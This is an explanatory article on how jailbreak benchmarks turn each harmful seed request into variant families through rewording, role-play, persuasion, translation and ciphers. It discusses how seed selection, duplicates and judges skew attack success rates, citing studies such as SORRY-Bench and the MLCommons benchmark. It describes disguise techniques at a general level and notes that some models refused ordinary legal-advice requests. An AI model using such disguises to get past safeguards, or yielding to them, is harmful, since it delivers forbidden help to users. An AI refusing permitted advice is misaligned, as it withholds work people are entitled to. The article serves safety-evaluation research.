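# Turning one harmful request into many jailbreak variants: how the test set shapes measured vulnerability

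## What is being measured, and why one request is tested in many forms

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce instructions for crimes, hateful text and other material that their developers do not want to supply. Developers usually counter this with refusal training, in which a model that can already follow instructions is trained further to decline requests that their usage rules forbid. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the forbidden help anyway. Safety testers therefore usually try a harmful request in many forms. They reword it, translate it, set it inside a story or encode it, and send every version to the model. They then report the share of attempts that worked, called the attack success rate (ASR), which developers and researchers use to compare models, defences and attack methods.

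Definitions of a jailbreak differ in what the prompt must get past. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent refusal training, and OpenAI tested them on the main model alone, with the finished product's safeguards turned off. Anthropic defines jailbreaks more broadly, as unusual ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A prompt that works on the model alone may well fail against the product, so an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing which one the testers attacked.

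### Why a plain refusal says little

Refusal training in its traditional form teaches a yes-or-no boundary based on the intent that the model reads in the request, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes it. A disguise changes the wording and leaves the intent alone. If the model has learned to recognise harm partly by the way people usually phrase it, a rephrased request can land on the permitted side of the boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) summarises recent work as finding that safety built around refusals can stay shallow, resting on surface behaviour. (OpenAI's 2025 paper proposes rewarding models for the safety of the answer instead, which shifts the target of training but doesn't remove the need to test disguises.)

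The clearest recent numbers come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then under eleven kinds of disguise. Each of eleven hazard categories had 24 requests, which gives 192 answers to undisguised requests per category. For violent crimes, three of those answers (1.56%) were unsafe, and the unsafe share rose to 16.67% when the requests were disguised. For indiscriminate weapons, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. The undisguised results alone would suggest that the models handle these two categories far better than, for example, privacy violations, where the unsafe share was 17.71%. Under disguise, most of that difference disappeared, and all eleven categories fell between about 15% and 23%. Maple and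 colleagues attribute this to the categories with the firmest refusals having the most refusal behaviour for a disguise to bypass.

Disguising a request can also make unsafe answers less common. Across all categories, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, but it fell for sexual content, and three of the eight models gave unsafe answers less often to disguised requests. These models may have recognised the disguise and refused because of it, or they may have failed to understand the prompt. The automated judge made many errors, so these percentages are approximate. Still, a model's refusal rate on plain requests poorly predicts its rate on disguised ones, which can be higher or lower, so it is worth measuring the disguised rate directly.

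XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* (January 2026) found a similar split in models from leading developers. They scored well on standard safety benchmarks, but their worst-case safety scores under jailbreak attacks were 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### The table behind the rate

In nearly every study of this kind, the results for each target model (the model under test) can be arranged in the same kind of table. Each row is a seed request, the original harmful request in plain words. Each column is a transformation, a rule or process that rewords, reframes or encodes a seed request while keeping its aim. Applying one transformation to one seed request gives a variant, and all the variants in a row form that seed request's variant family. The testers send each variant to the target model and pass the answer to a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another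 model. The cell for that variant contains 1 if the judge decides the attack succeeded and 0 if not.

Here is an invented example with four seed requests and three transformations.

| Seed request | Plain | Role-play | Translation | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "Plain" column, the model answers one of the four undisguised seed requests unsafely, a baseline rate of 25%. Five of the other twelve cells are successes, an ASR of about 42%. Maple and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the Resilience Gap, here about 17 percentage points. The rate also depends on how the cells are combined. Some studies, for example, would report 75%, because three of the four seed requests succeeded in at least one disguise.

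The same design also works with harmless requests. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (2026) applies it to a search system for public services such as parking and visas. The test set changes each of 24 ordinary queries (six services, two locations, two languages) in seven ways, such as paraphrasing the query or adding an irrelevant old date. The resulting 168 queries have the same correct answers as the originals.

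Published tables often don't show results for each seed request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers 17 systems and the 20 transformations of SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests with standard rewordings: six writing styles, five persuasion styles, four ciphers and five translations. The resulting 340 figures show which transformations worked on which systems, but not which requests they worked for, because each figure is an average over seed requests. The paper also warns that a low figure under a cipher may mean that the system failed to decode the message or carry out the task, which the table does not distinguish from a refusal.

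### Notation, and what the judge compares

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a compact notation. A seed request is $P$. A transformation $\tau$ turns it into a variant $\tau(P)$. The target model $L$ returns an answer $L(\tau(P))$, and the judge $J$ takes that answer together with the seed request and returns 1 or 0. The attack succeeds when

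$$J(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1.$$

The plain request fits the same formula, with a $\tau$ that changes nothing. For $n$ seed requests the baseline rate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i);\,P_i),$$

and for $K$ transformations, each applied to every seed request, the share of successful cells is

$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(L(\tau_k(P_i));\,P_i).$$

Maple and colleagues compute attack success rate (ASR) as a share of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading in much of the literature, where ASR is the share of goals achieved. Each seed request counts as one goal, however many attacks the testers tried on it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also define ASR as the share of goals achieved.

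$L$ also depends on settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At ordinary temperatures, the model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next, so a cell that holds one answer shows only one of the answers the model could have given.

In the success formula, the judge compares the answer with $P$, the original aim, and not with $\tau(P)$, the prompt that the model received. If a rewording accidentally turns a request for help with a crime into a question about how the police investigate it, a helpful answer will address the variant without helping with the seed request. The judge can detect this only by comparing the answer with $P$.

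Alterations that accidentally remove a request's harmful intent are especially common among apparent jailbreak successes, where they distort the results most. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether automatically altered requests kept the harmful intent of the originals. In a general sample, 134 of 150 did (89.3%). Among alterations that had apparently turned a refusal into compliance, only 88 of 312 did (28.2%). The drop is presumably a selection effect. A well-behaved model will answer a request once the harm is removed, so faulty variants are overrepresented among the apparent successes. Checking only a random sample of variants would have missed most of the problem.

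### What the rate is an estimate of

Suppose one jailbreak method scores 0.65 on a model and an older method scores 0.40. Chouldechova and colleagues ask what can be concluded from this difference, and compare the case with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, versus 40% on the standard one. The doctors want to know how future patients will do, and the observed survival rates are evidence about that. In statistical terms, the observed rate is an estimate, and the unknown quantity it gives evidence about is the estimand. If the trial had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, the estimands would not match, and enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison.

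For jailbreaks, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until someone states a threat model. In ordinary security work a threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three components. The success criterion, $s$, is the verdict that an ideal judge would reach on any answer; the real judge $J$ is an imperfect substitute for it. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, is the population of harmful requests that the testers care about, and the seed requests in the table stand in for it. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model and the resources available. For a single transformation $\tau$ and one answer per request, the estimand is

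$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\big],$$

the chance that a request drawn from the population succeeds under that disguise.

Changing any component changes $\alpha$, even when the model stays the same. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends a single prompt, sees only the answer and cannot use it to make another attempt. OpenAI tests Astra against a fixed set of prompts and, separately, against attackers who adapt over several turns and have a budget of attempts. In the second test, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures robustness as the time needed to break a model, which in one case was about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests. A low value on one of these measures doesn't imply a low value on another.

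The population of requests must be defined with the same care. If it consists of the harmful requests that users of a deployed system send, $\alpha$ describes a real-world rate. More often it is whatever the compilers of a list had in mind. OpenAI warns that results on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent performance on real traffic. It also reports 95% confidence intervals for its refusal rates on the fixed set, but these cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts and do not establish which population the prompts represent.

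There is a gap in this scheme that matters a great deal for variant families. The columns of the table are a sample too. Three or twenty disguises stand in for all the disguises that an attacker might use, yet the threat model above contains a distribution over requests and none over transformations, which enter only through the conditions and the method that generates them. Writing the missing part down would take a second distribution, $\mathcal{Q}$, from which to draw $\tau$:

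$$\alpha_{\mathcal{Q}} = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D},\ \tau \sim \mathcal{Q}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\big].$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ might describe the disguises that real users try, those in the research literature, or those that a skilled attacker could devise in a week. Testers seldom say which. MLCommons goes further than most by publishing a classification of 17 disguise mechanisms in eight categories and implementing at least one attack from each category. This ensures breadth but doesn't establish how much weight each mechanism deserves. Many attacks also have adjustable settings, so, as Maple and colleagues note, the ASR reported for a single named attack may reflect just one configuration.

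### Finding a weakness and measuring one

How much the missing distribution matters depends on what the variants are for. If the aim is to find out whether a model can be made to give some kind of harmful help, one confirmed success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) used in this way as an "existence proof". Testers can pick variants on a hunch, drop the ones that fail and pursue the ones that look promising without weakening the proof, because they aren't calculating a success rate.

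Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks is an example of this kind of work. Researchers submit individual jailbreaks, and the scale grades each from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The scoring does not use an ASR, and Anthropic can raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable technique if a single output is dangerous enough.

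Measuring how weak a model is requires more from the test set. Nguyen and colleagues note that a successful attack demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models. Consistency is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on which attempts the testers include. In the invented table, changing the set of disguises changes the ASR even though the model stays the same. Removing the role-play column lowers the ASR from 42% to 25%, which matches the baseline and eliminates the Resilience Gap. Adding a second role-play disguise that behaves just like the first to the original table raises the ASR to 50%.

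A test set assembled to find weaknesses is therefore a poor measuring tool unless its users keep in mind how it was built. In the study of public-service search, the designers wrote the seven changes after an audit, when they already knew where the system was weak. They state unusually plainly that the set is meant to expose mechanisms, not to estimate a failure rate in use.

Attacker models generated the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set under instructions to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected for that reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned to refuse the attacks it was trained on, but those prompts were also written to break its predecessors. Some of Astra's lead on this set may therefore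 come from the prompts having targeted older models. In a separate post on Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is large, but the two percentages don't show whether it would be as large on prompts written to break Astra.

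## Choosing the original requests

Every variant takes its aim from a seed request, so a flaw in the seed recurs in all of its variants. If a seed on a list of harmful requests is actually harmless, a helpful answer to it does no damage, and neither does a helpful answer to its translation or role-play version. Comparing the answer with the seed exposes variants that have lost their harmful aim, but it can't catch this flaw because the seed never had one. A judge that checks only whether the answer fulfils the request will count all of these helpful answers as successful jailbreaks.

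A little algebra gives the effect on the totals. Let $h$ be the share of seed requests that are harmless, and assume that the model answers these in every form and the judge counts every answer as a success. For the remaining, harmful seed requests, let $b$ be the baseline rate and $a$ the ASR, as a share of answers. The testers will then report

$$\text{baseline} = h + (1-h)\,b, \qquad \text{ASR} = h + (1-h)\,a, \qquad \text{Resilience Gap} = (1-h)(a-b).$$

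If $h$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.05 and $a$ is 0.30, the reported baseline is 24% and the ASR is 44%, so the Resilience Gap shrinks from 25 points to 20. Including harmless seed requests therefore understates both the model's safety and the effectiveness of the disguises.

Requests that no text answer could fulfil cause the opposite error, because their rows contain only 0s. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report in *JailbreakBench* that many existing sets contain such requests, as well as duplicates. They made sure each of their own 100 harmful requests was distinct and could be fulfilled in text. They also told their judge to mark an answer safe if the request itself is not harmful, which gives some protection against harmless seed requests, provided the judge notices them.

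### Requests that were never harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless seed requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The comparison used 160 requests labeled harmful, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Baseline rates were high, from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not really harmful. Some of the adult-content requests asked for tips on using dating apps or for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

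Chouldechova and colleagues then checked each of the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten asked whether the model "can" do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a campaign, a group of voters or an issue. A model could truthfully answer yes without doing anything the policy forbids.

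The sample answers from Llama 3 support this. When asked for a large number of campaign posts, the model requested more details. When asked for a series of campaign emails, it wrote three thin examples, two of which read like a company's marketing. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported a jailbreak success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly bans such uses. Because that figure is based on these ten requests, it is very weak evidence about whether the models enforce the ban.

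The check graded only ten requests individually, so it doesn't establish what share of the 160 were harmless. The borderline verdicts also depend on how one reads the policy, which forbids "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, and general advice might count as facilitating. Still, anyone planning a test can easily copy the procedure by writing down the rule that a request is supposed to break and asking whether a fully compliant answer would break it.

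### Balanced topics, contested harms

A set of valid requests can still overrepresent some topics. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) sorted the requests from ten earlier datasets into a common list of topics and found large imbalances. Fraud and sexual content, for example, had nearly three times as many requests as self-harm. An overall rate from such data mostly reflects the topics that earlier authors happened to write about.

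To correct this, Xie and colleagues drew up 44 topics and collected ten requests for each, 440 in all. They first merged the earlier lists of topics and split broad headings such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones. GPT-4 then assigned the old requests to topics, and four of the researchers reviewed those that didn't fit and revised the topics until all four agreed the list was finished. Nine people then filled the topics, reusing or editing old requests where possible and writing new ones for the rest. Only 26 of the final 440 are identical to an earlier request.

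The writing rules guard against the problem in the political category. Each request had to be specific and have a clear unsafe intention, and the collectors excluded questions that a model could answer safely without refusing. They also phrased every request as an instruction to keep the style constant, so that a later change of style, such as turning the instruction into a question, can count as a transformation.

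An equal number of requests per topic is still a weighting, because it makes crimes against animals count as much as fraud in the overall rate, regardless of which is more common or more dangerous. In the notation of the previous section, Xie and colleagues chose a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that gives each topic a weight of 1/44. This weighting is clearer than one inherited from earlier authors' habits, but it doesn't reflect what users ask for.

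The topics also include many that developers disagree on. Twenty-four topics cover hate speech and assistance with crimes, 15 are "potentially inappropriate", and the last five concern advice that a model may not be qualified to give. The seed requests include one for help with a lease contract for a house in New Jersey and one for ways to lower high blood pressure quickly. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for it.

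Because 200 of the 440 requests belong to these last two groups, a model that refused every request about hate or crime and answered the rest would score 45%. GPT-4o answered 30%, but that rate alone doesn't show how much serious harm it would assist with. Dropping those 200 requests wouldn't fix this, because some, such as those promoting extremism, are plainly dangerous. Xie and colleagues intended users to pick out the topics that matter to them, which is better than relying on the overall rate.

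Disagreement over which topics models should refuse can also look like a change in safety. Earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on adult content, whereas GPT-4o answered most of them. This matches a policy OpenAI published in May 2024 that permits discussion of adult topics. GPT-4o therefore probably answered more of these requests because OpenAI decided to allow them, not because its defences were weaker.

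The choice of seed requests can move the baseline rate a long way, as two older models show:

| Seed requests | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, 160 requests | 31% | 52% |
| Xie and colleagues, 440 requests | 14% | 35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 50 requests | 0% | 4% to 30%, depending on the judge |

The three studies used different judges and settings, and Xie and colleagues strongly caution against direct comparisons between benchmarks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the seed requests. But judging is unlikely to explain all of the differences in their results, since Nguyen and colleagues applied three very different judges to Llama 2 and all three gave 0%.

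Comparisons between topics within one test set have a similar weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test designers rarely try to match the difficulty of requests across topics. A model may face the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate, so a difference between the two rates could come entirely from the difficulty of the requests.

The source of the requests can also affect the measured success rate. Chao and colleagues took some of their 100 requests from older sets and wrote the rest themselves. One attack on Vicuna succeeded on 83% of the requests from AdvBench, a widely used older set, but on only 58% of the new ones. They attribute lower rates on their own requests to a different mix of topics. But AdvBench supplied only 18 requests, and the same attack on GPT-4 did slightly better on the new requests (31% against 28%), so these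 results are weak evidence that either source is easier in general.

### Choosing requests by how models answer them

For the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, Maple and colleagues selected 264 seed requests partly by testing how models responded to them. They chose the eight models under test mainly by their downloads in the previous month. They implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the count because of a problem in judging it automatically.

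They selected the seed requests as follows:

1. They started with about 12,000 prompts from the public practice set of AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, and collected answers from 12 models.
2. In each hazard category, they kept the prompts that at least two of the 12 models answered unsafely, according to the benchmark's judge.
3. They ranked the remaining prompts by the number of models that answered safely, with the highest number first.
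4. They kept the top 75 in each category as candidates.
5. Two people picked 24 of the 75, preferring prompts with a clear harmful aim that were short, direct, grammatically clear and easy to transform in many ways.

The two unsafe answers are meant to show that a request can draw out harmful content. The many safe answers show that most models recognise the harm, so there is some safe behaviour for a jailbreak to break. Maple and colleagues left out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice on subjects such as law and medicine. The AILuminate standard allows full answers there if the model adds a disclaimer, and they reasoned that someone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer. SORRY-Bench includes this kind of request, so the two benchmarks' overall rates differ in what they measure as well as in size.

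Step 2 discards requests that all 12 models, or all but one, answered safely, and step 3 ranks the remaining requests lower the more models answered them unsafely. This leaves a narrow band that starts at exactly two unsafe answers out of 12, or 16.7%. If a category had 1,000 prompts, of which 700 drew at most one unsafe answer, 120 drew exactly two and 180 drew more, all 75 candidates would come from the group of 120, and the benchmark would include none of the other 880.

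The baseline rate therefore depends partly on the selection rule. With no minimum number of unsafe answers, the ranking would have favoured requests that all 12 models handled safely, and the baseline would probably have been close to zero. With a minimum of six, it would probably have been much higher than the 11.08% that Maple and colleagues report. Whether the rule used raises or lowers the baseline compared with a random sample depends on how many requests it removes from each end of the range, from those with the fewest unsafe answers to those with the most.

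The rule also affects how far an attack can raise the rate. The Resilience Gap can't exceed 100% minus the baseline, so it can reach at most 89 points with a baseline of 11%, but only 50 with seed requests that models already answered unsafely half the time. If an answer is already unsafe, disguising the request can't add a new failure, though it can lead the model to refuse. Maple and colleagues make the same point about hazards with high baselines, where the rate can rise less.

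The 11 hazard categories have similar rates under disguise but very different baselines, so their order by Resilience Gap is largely their baseline order reversed. Different seed requests could therefore have ranked the hazards differently.

The screening results also poorly predicted how the tested models would respond. Every candidate request had drawn unsafe answers from at least 16.7% of the screening models, but the baseline on the eight tested models was below 16.7% in eight of the 11 categories. The screening panel may have contained weaker models. Chance probably contributed too, since a request picked because it drew two unsafe answers once will often draw fewer the next time.

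Judging errors are another possible cause. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to plain requests, and each error is independent. Among 1,000 requests that all 12 models answered safely, about 100 would then receive exactly two false flags. The ranking would put these requests at the top, and there would be more than enough of them to fill the 75 places. Real errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of answer, so the true number could be quite different, but a threshold of two gives limited protection against these errors. The main safeguard against harmless seed requests here is the human reviewers, who looked for a clear harmful aim.

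Their other preferences narrow the set further. Models probably recognise harm most easily in short, direct requests, which would lower the baseline. Such requests also keep their meaning under many kinds of disguise, which would tend to raise the ASR. Both effects would make the Resilience Gap wider than it would be for the longer, vaguer requests that real users may send. The choice is reasonable for a benchmark that has to apply very different transformations to the same requests, but it is another reason the results don't describe a hazard as a whole. Maple and colleagues say that the seed set is not a random sample of each hazard.

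The filter is most likely to remove requests that nearly every model refuses. If developers train hardest against the most dangerous requests, it will remove many of those, and the reported rate for a category such as indiscriminate weapons may be a poor guide to its worst cases. The prompts also come from a public source, so developers could have trained on them. That would lower the baseline without necessarily making the model more resistant to disguises. Maple and colleagues intend to draw future seed requests from AILuminate's private test set.

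### Near-identical requests

A seed set may also contain fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity between every pair of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Over 45% of the requests were near-identical to at least one other at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. HarmBench, another popular set, had fewer duplicates, with 16% of its requests matching another even at the looser threshold of 0.85.

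No similarity threshold is generally accepted, and harmful requests tend to share phrases, so Golchin and Wetter used a set of school mathematics problems for comparison. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of the mathematics problems. Some of the AdvBench matches at that threshold may be requests with similar wording but different aims, though this explanation is less plausible for the matches at 0.95 and above.

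Golchin and Wetter argue that each group of duplicates amounts to a single harmful intent, so one answer is enough to test it. Extra copies add little information but make the ASR look more precise than it is. They also give the repeated request more weight. In the invented table of the previous section, the ASR was 42%. Adding two copies of request D, which failed in every disguise, lowers it to 28%, while adding two copies of request B raises it to 50%, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Transformations make the problem worse, because each copy of a seed request is turned into a full set of variants.

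Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of this by using a subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had picked to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. It contains 50 requests, less than a tenth of the original, so each request accounts for two percentage points when success is measured as the share of goals achieved. Many other sets are also too small to lose many requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) gives the usual size as 100 to 500 harmful prompts and notes that researchers choose subsets inconsistently. Two studies that both name AdvBench as their source may therefore have tested different requests.

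When two requests are near-duplicates, with the same aim in slightly different words, testers can keep one as the seed request and move the other into its variant family as a paraphrase instead of discarding it. Testers can then compare the answers to see whether a small change of wording alters them.

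## Turning one request into a family of variants

A user might ask a chatbot to write a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited. This could serve as a mild seed request because fake reviews mislead customers. The simplest disguises change only the wording. A tester can turn the instruction into a question, replace words with synonyms, add slang or misspell a few words. A persuasive version adds a reason to comply, such as arguing that the review will hurt nobody or claiming that an expert approves of it. A role-play version asks for the review as part of a scene between two characters. The tester can also translate the request into Tamil or put it into Morse code.

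Testers often have another language model rewrite the request. This is fast, but that model has its own safety training and may refuse or quietly soften the request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) instead used Google Translate, which translates whatever it receives. The study paraphrased each request by translating it into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* relied mostly on small mechanical edits, such as inserting or deleting an adjective, changing "I" to "a person", or replacing the social group named in a request with another.

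### Fixed and fitted variants

Ciphers and templates change every request in the same way. A template is a fixed text with a slot for any seed request, so if it works for the restaurant review but fails for a scam email, the difference must come from the requests or from chance. Other researchers can also reproduce the variants exactly.

A persuasive argument usually has to fit the request. If GPT-4 writes a separate argument for each seed request, persuasion may work better for the restaurant review simply because GPT-4 wrote a better argument for it. This makes comparisons between requests harder to interpret. Models can still be compared fairly as long as they all receive the same finished text, as in *Single Canonical Prompts*.

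Some attack programs also adapt the prompt to the target model, revising it based on the model's answers and trying again. Each model then receives different prompts, so the results show how well the models withstand the same attack procedure with the same number of attempts, rather than how they respond to the same text.

*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) avoided this by generating all its variants before the tests. One of its methods needed feedback, which came from an undefended stand-in that answered everything. Feedback from the target would have steered the method towards getting past the refusals that the study was meant to measure. An attacker with live feedback might find prompts that the prepared set missed, so the study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds. This assumes that the counted successes are real, but faulty variants or a lenient judge can push the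 measured rate above the true one.

The separation between building attacks and testing models can also fail by accident. Maple and colleagues exclude from their benchmark any model that helped to create its attacks, but they found after the tests that one had slipped through. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had helped to generate the prompts for one attack, and a compressed version of it was among the eight tested models. They kept both and warn that this model's Resilience Gap may be too large. The possible error is limited. If the model's unsafe rate over eleven equally weighted attacks is $R$, and the affected attack succeeded every time, then removing that attack lowers the rate by

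$$R - \frac{11R-1}{10} = \frac{1-R}{10}.$$

With $R$ at 0.3, that is at most 7 percentage points.

*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (Kim, Na and Choi, 2025) describes fixed templates as stable and reproducible, but too uniform to represent what attackers write. Templates that a model generates afresh are more varied and realistic, but they can make the harmful aim less clear. When GPT-4o sorted 1,500 of these generated prompts by topic, few fell under adult content or child exploitation.

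Kim and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model works the request into several places in an existing template. They made 440 prompts this way, from 20 templates and 22 requests, and another 440 from fixed templates. The adapted prompts were more than five times as spread out on two standard measures of the distance between texts' numerical representations in a language model. Both useful variety and accidental changes of meaning can increase the spread, so a larger spread isn't necessarily better.

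### SORRY-Bench: 20 transformations of 440 requests

Xie and colleagues applied the same 20 transformations to each of their 440 seed requests, which gave 8,800 variants.

| Group | Transformations | How the variants were made |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style (6) | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play, misspellings | GPT-4 rewrote each request after seeing examples |
| Persuasion (5) | Logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence-based persuasion, misrepresentation | GPT-4 rewrote each request after seeing examples |
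| Encoding (4) | ASCII number codes, Morse code, Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet), Atbash cipher (reversed alphabet) | Fixed rules, plus a standard text with worked examples |
| Language (5) | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Simplified Chinese, French | Google Translate |

The four encodings are the same for every request, while the eleven styles and persuasion techniques vary with the request. Translation is in between, because one program translates every request but handles some better than others. Xie and colleagues took the transformations from earlier research, choosing changes that real users might make.

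Applying every transformation to every request makes paired comparisons possible. Suppose the testers had instead put half the requests into slang and the other half into French. If the slang half happened to contain more requests for legal advice, which most models answer, slang would look like the better disguise. In the full table, both transformations face the same 440 requests. Let $u$ be the number of seed requests for which only the slang variant succeeds, and $v$ the number for which only the French variant succeeds. The difference between their success rates is then

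$$\frac{u - v}{n}.$$

If $u$ is 50 and $v$ is 28, slang is ahead by 22 out of 440, or 5 percentage points. Requests that the model answers in both forms, or refuses in both, don't change the numerator. A harmless seed request that the model answers in every form therefore can't favour either transformation, but it does add to $n$, which makes the difference look smaller.

*Specification-Based Testing* gave up this kind of comparison to get more variety. Its program repeatedly picked a random prompt from a pool, applied a random edit and put the result back in the pool if it passed some checks. A single variant could go through several edits, and different seed requests received different ones, so the results can show that small edits change a model's behaviour but are poorly suited to ranking the edits.

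Pairing also can't separate the effects of changes made together. Adapting a request for a Korean audience might change both the language and the places and institutions it mentions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) therefore uses four versions of its culture-specific tasks: the English original, a Korean translation, and versions adapted to Korea in English and in Korean. Comparing the original with its translation isolates the effect of language, and comparing the two English versions isolates the effect of setting.

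### The MLCommons taxonomy

Xie and colleagues took their list from earlier studies, so it covers what those studies happened to try. MLCommons wanted a classification that would show which kinds of attack a benchmark includes and which it omits. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sorted attacks by how the prompt works on the model, regardless of the harm it seeks. Their taxonomy has four families:

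| Family | What the attacker changes | Main division within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording, while keeping the meaning | Edits for a single prompt, or edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The representation or format of the text | Unusual characters and codes, or structured wrappers |
| Overt carriers | The rules or role that the model is openly told to adopt | Direct override, or role-play and templates |
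| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the parts of the prompt | Misleading context, or a request assembled from fragments |

These divisions give eight categories, which split into 17 mechanisms. For example, edits for a single prompt can change individual characters or rephrase whole expressions.

Maple and colleagues built the taxonomy by searching research and practitioner sources from 2015 to 2025, drafting a tree and sorting real attacks into it. They revised the tree until every attack had exactly one place and every mechanism had at least one real example. An attack that combines several tricks goes under the dominant one, so a role-play prompt with a few misspellings counts as role-play. This prevents double counting but leaves out prompts with no dominant trick.

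The taxonomy also excludes attacks that switch languages, although its design requirements mention translation and version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark included cross-language attacks. Five of SORRY-Bench's 20 transformations therefore fall outside it. SORRY-Bench's persuasion techniques would presumably count as misleading context, whereas *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) makes persuasion one of seven main families. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on language models into 507 types. These schemes differ in scope, so their counts aren't directly comparable, but a claim to cover every category clearly means more under some schemes than under others.

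A test set that fully covers a taxonomy includes at least one attack of each listed type. The MLCommons benchmark covers all eight of its categories but not all 17 mechanisms. It has twelve attacks, each assigned to one mechanism, so it covers at most twelve mechanisms. Maple and colleagues dropped the results for one attack in the misleading-context category, so the published rates reflect at most eleven. If it was the only attack in that category, the rates cover only seven of the eight categories.

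Covering a type of attack doesn't guarantee that the chosen example represents it well. A model may refuse a request in one role-play template and comply in another, or the testers may have implemented a strong attack badly. MLCommons (2026) acknowledges that each mechanism can take many surface forms and recommends testing several variants per mechanism, with written rules for choosing them.

### When a variant asks for something else

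The most serious fault in a variant is that it no longer asks for what the seed request did. A paraphrase of the restaurant request might drop the detail that the user has never been there, leaving an ordinary request for help with a review. Machine translation can also lose such a detail, as can a program that deletes adjectives, if it deletes "fake".

Added context can have the same effect without removing a word. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains sets of three prompts that share a task but differ in purpose: one is benign, one ambiguous and one malicious. Four human reviewers accepted the intended purpose of all the benign and malicious prompts and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. So changing a request's wording and context can reverse its purpose even when the task stays the same.

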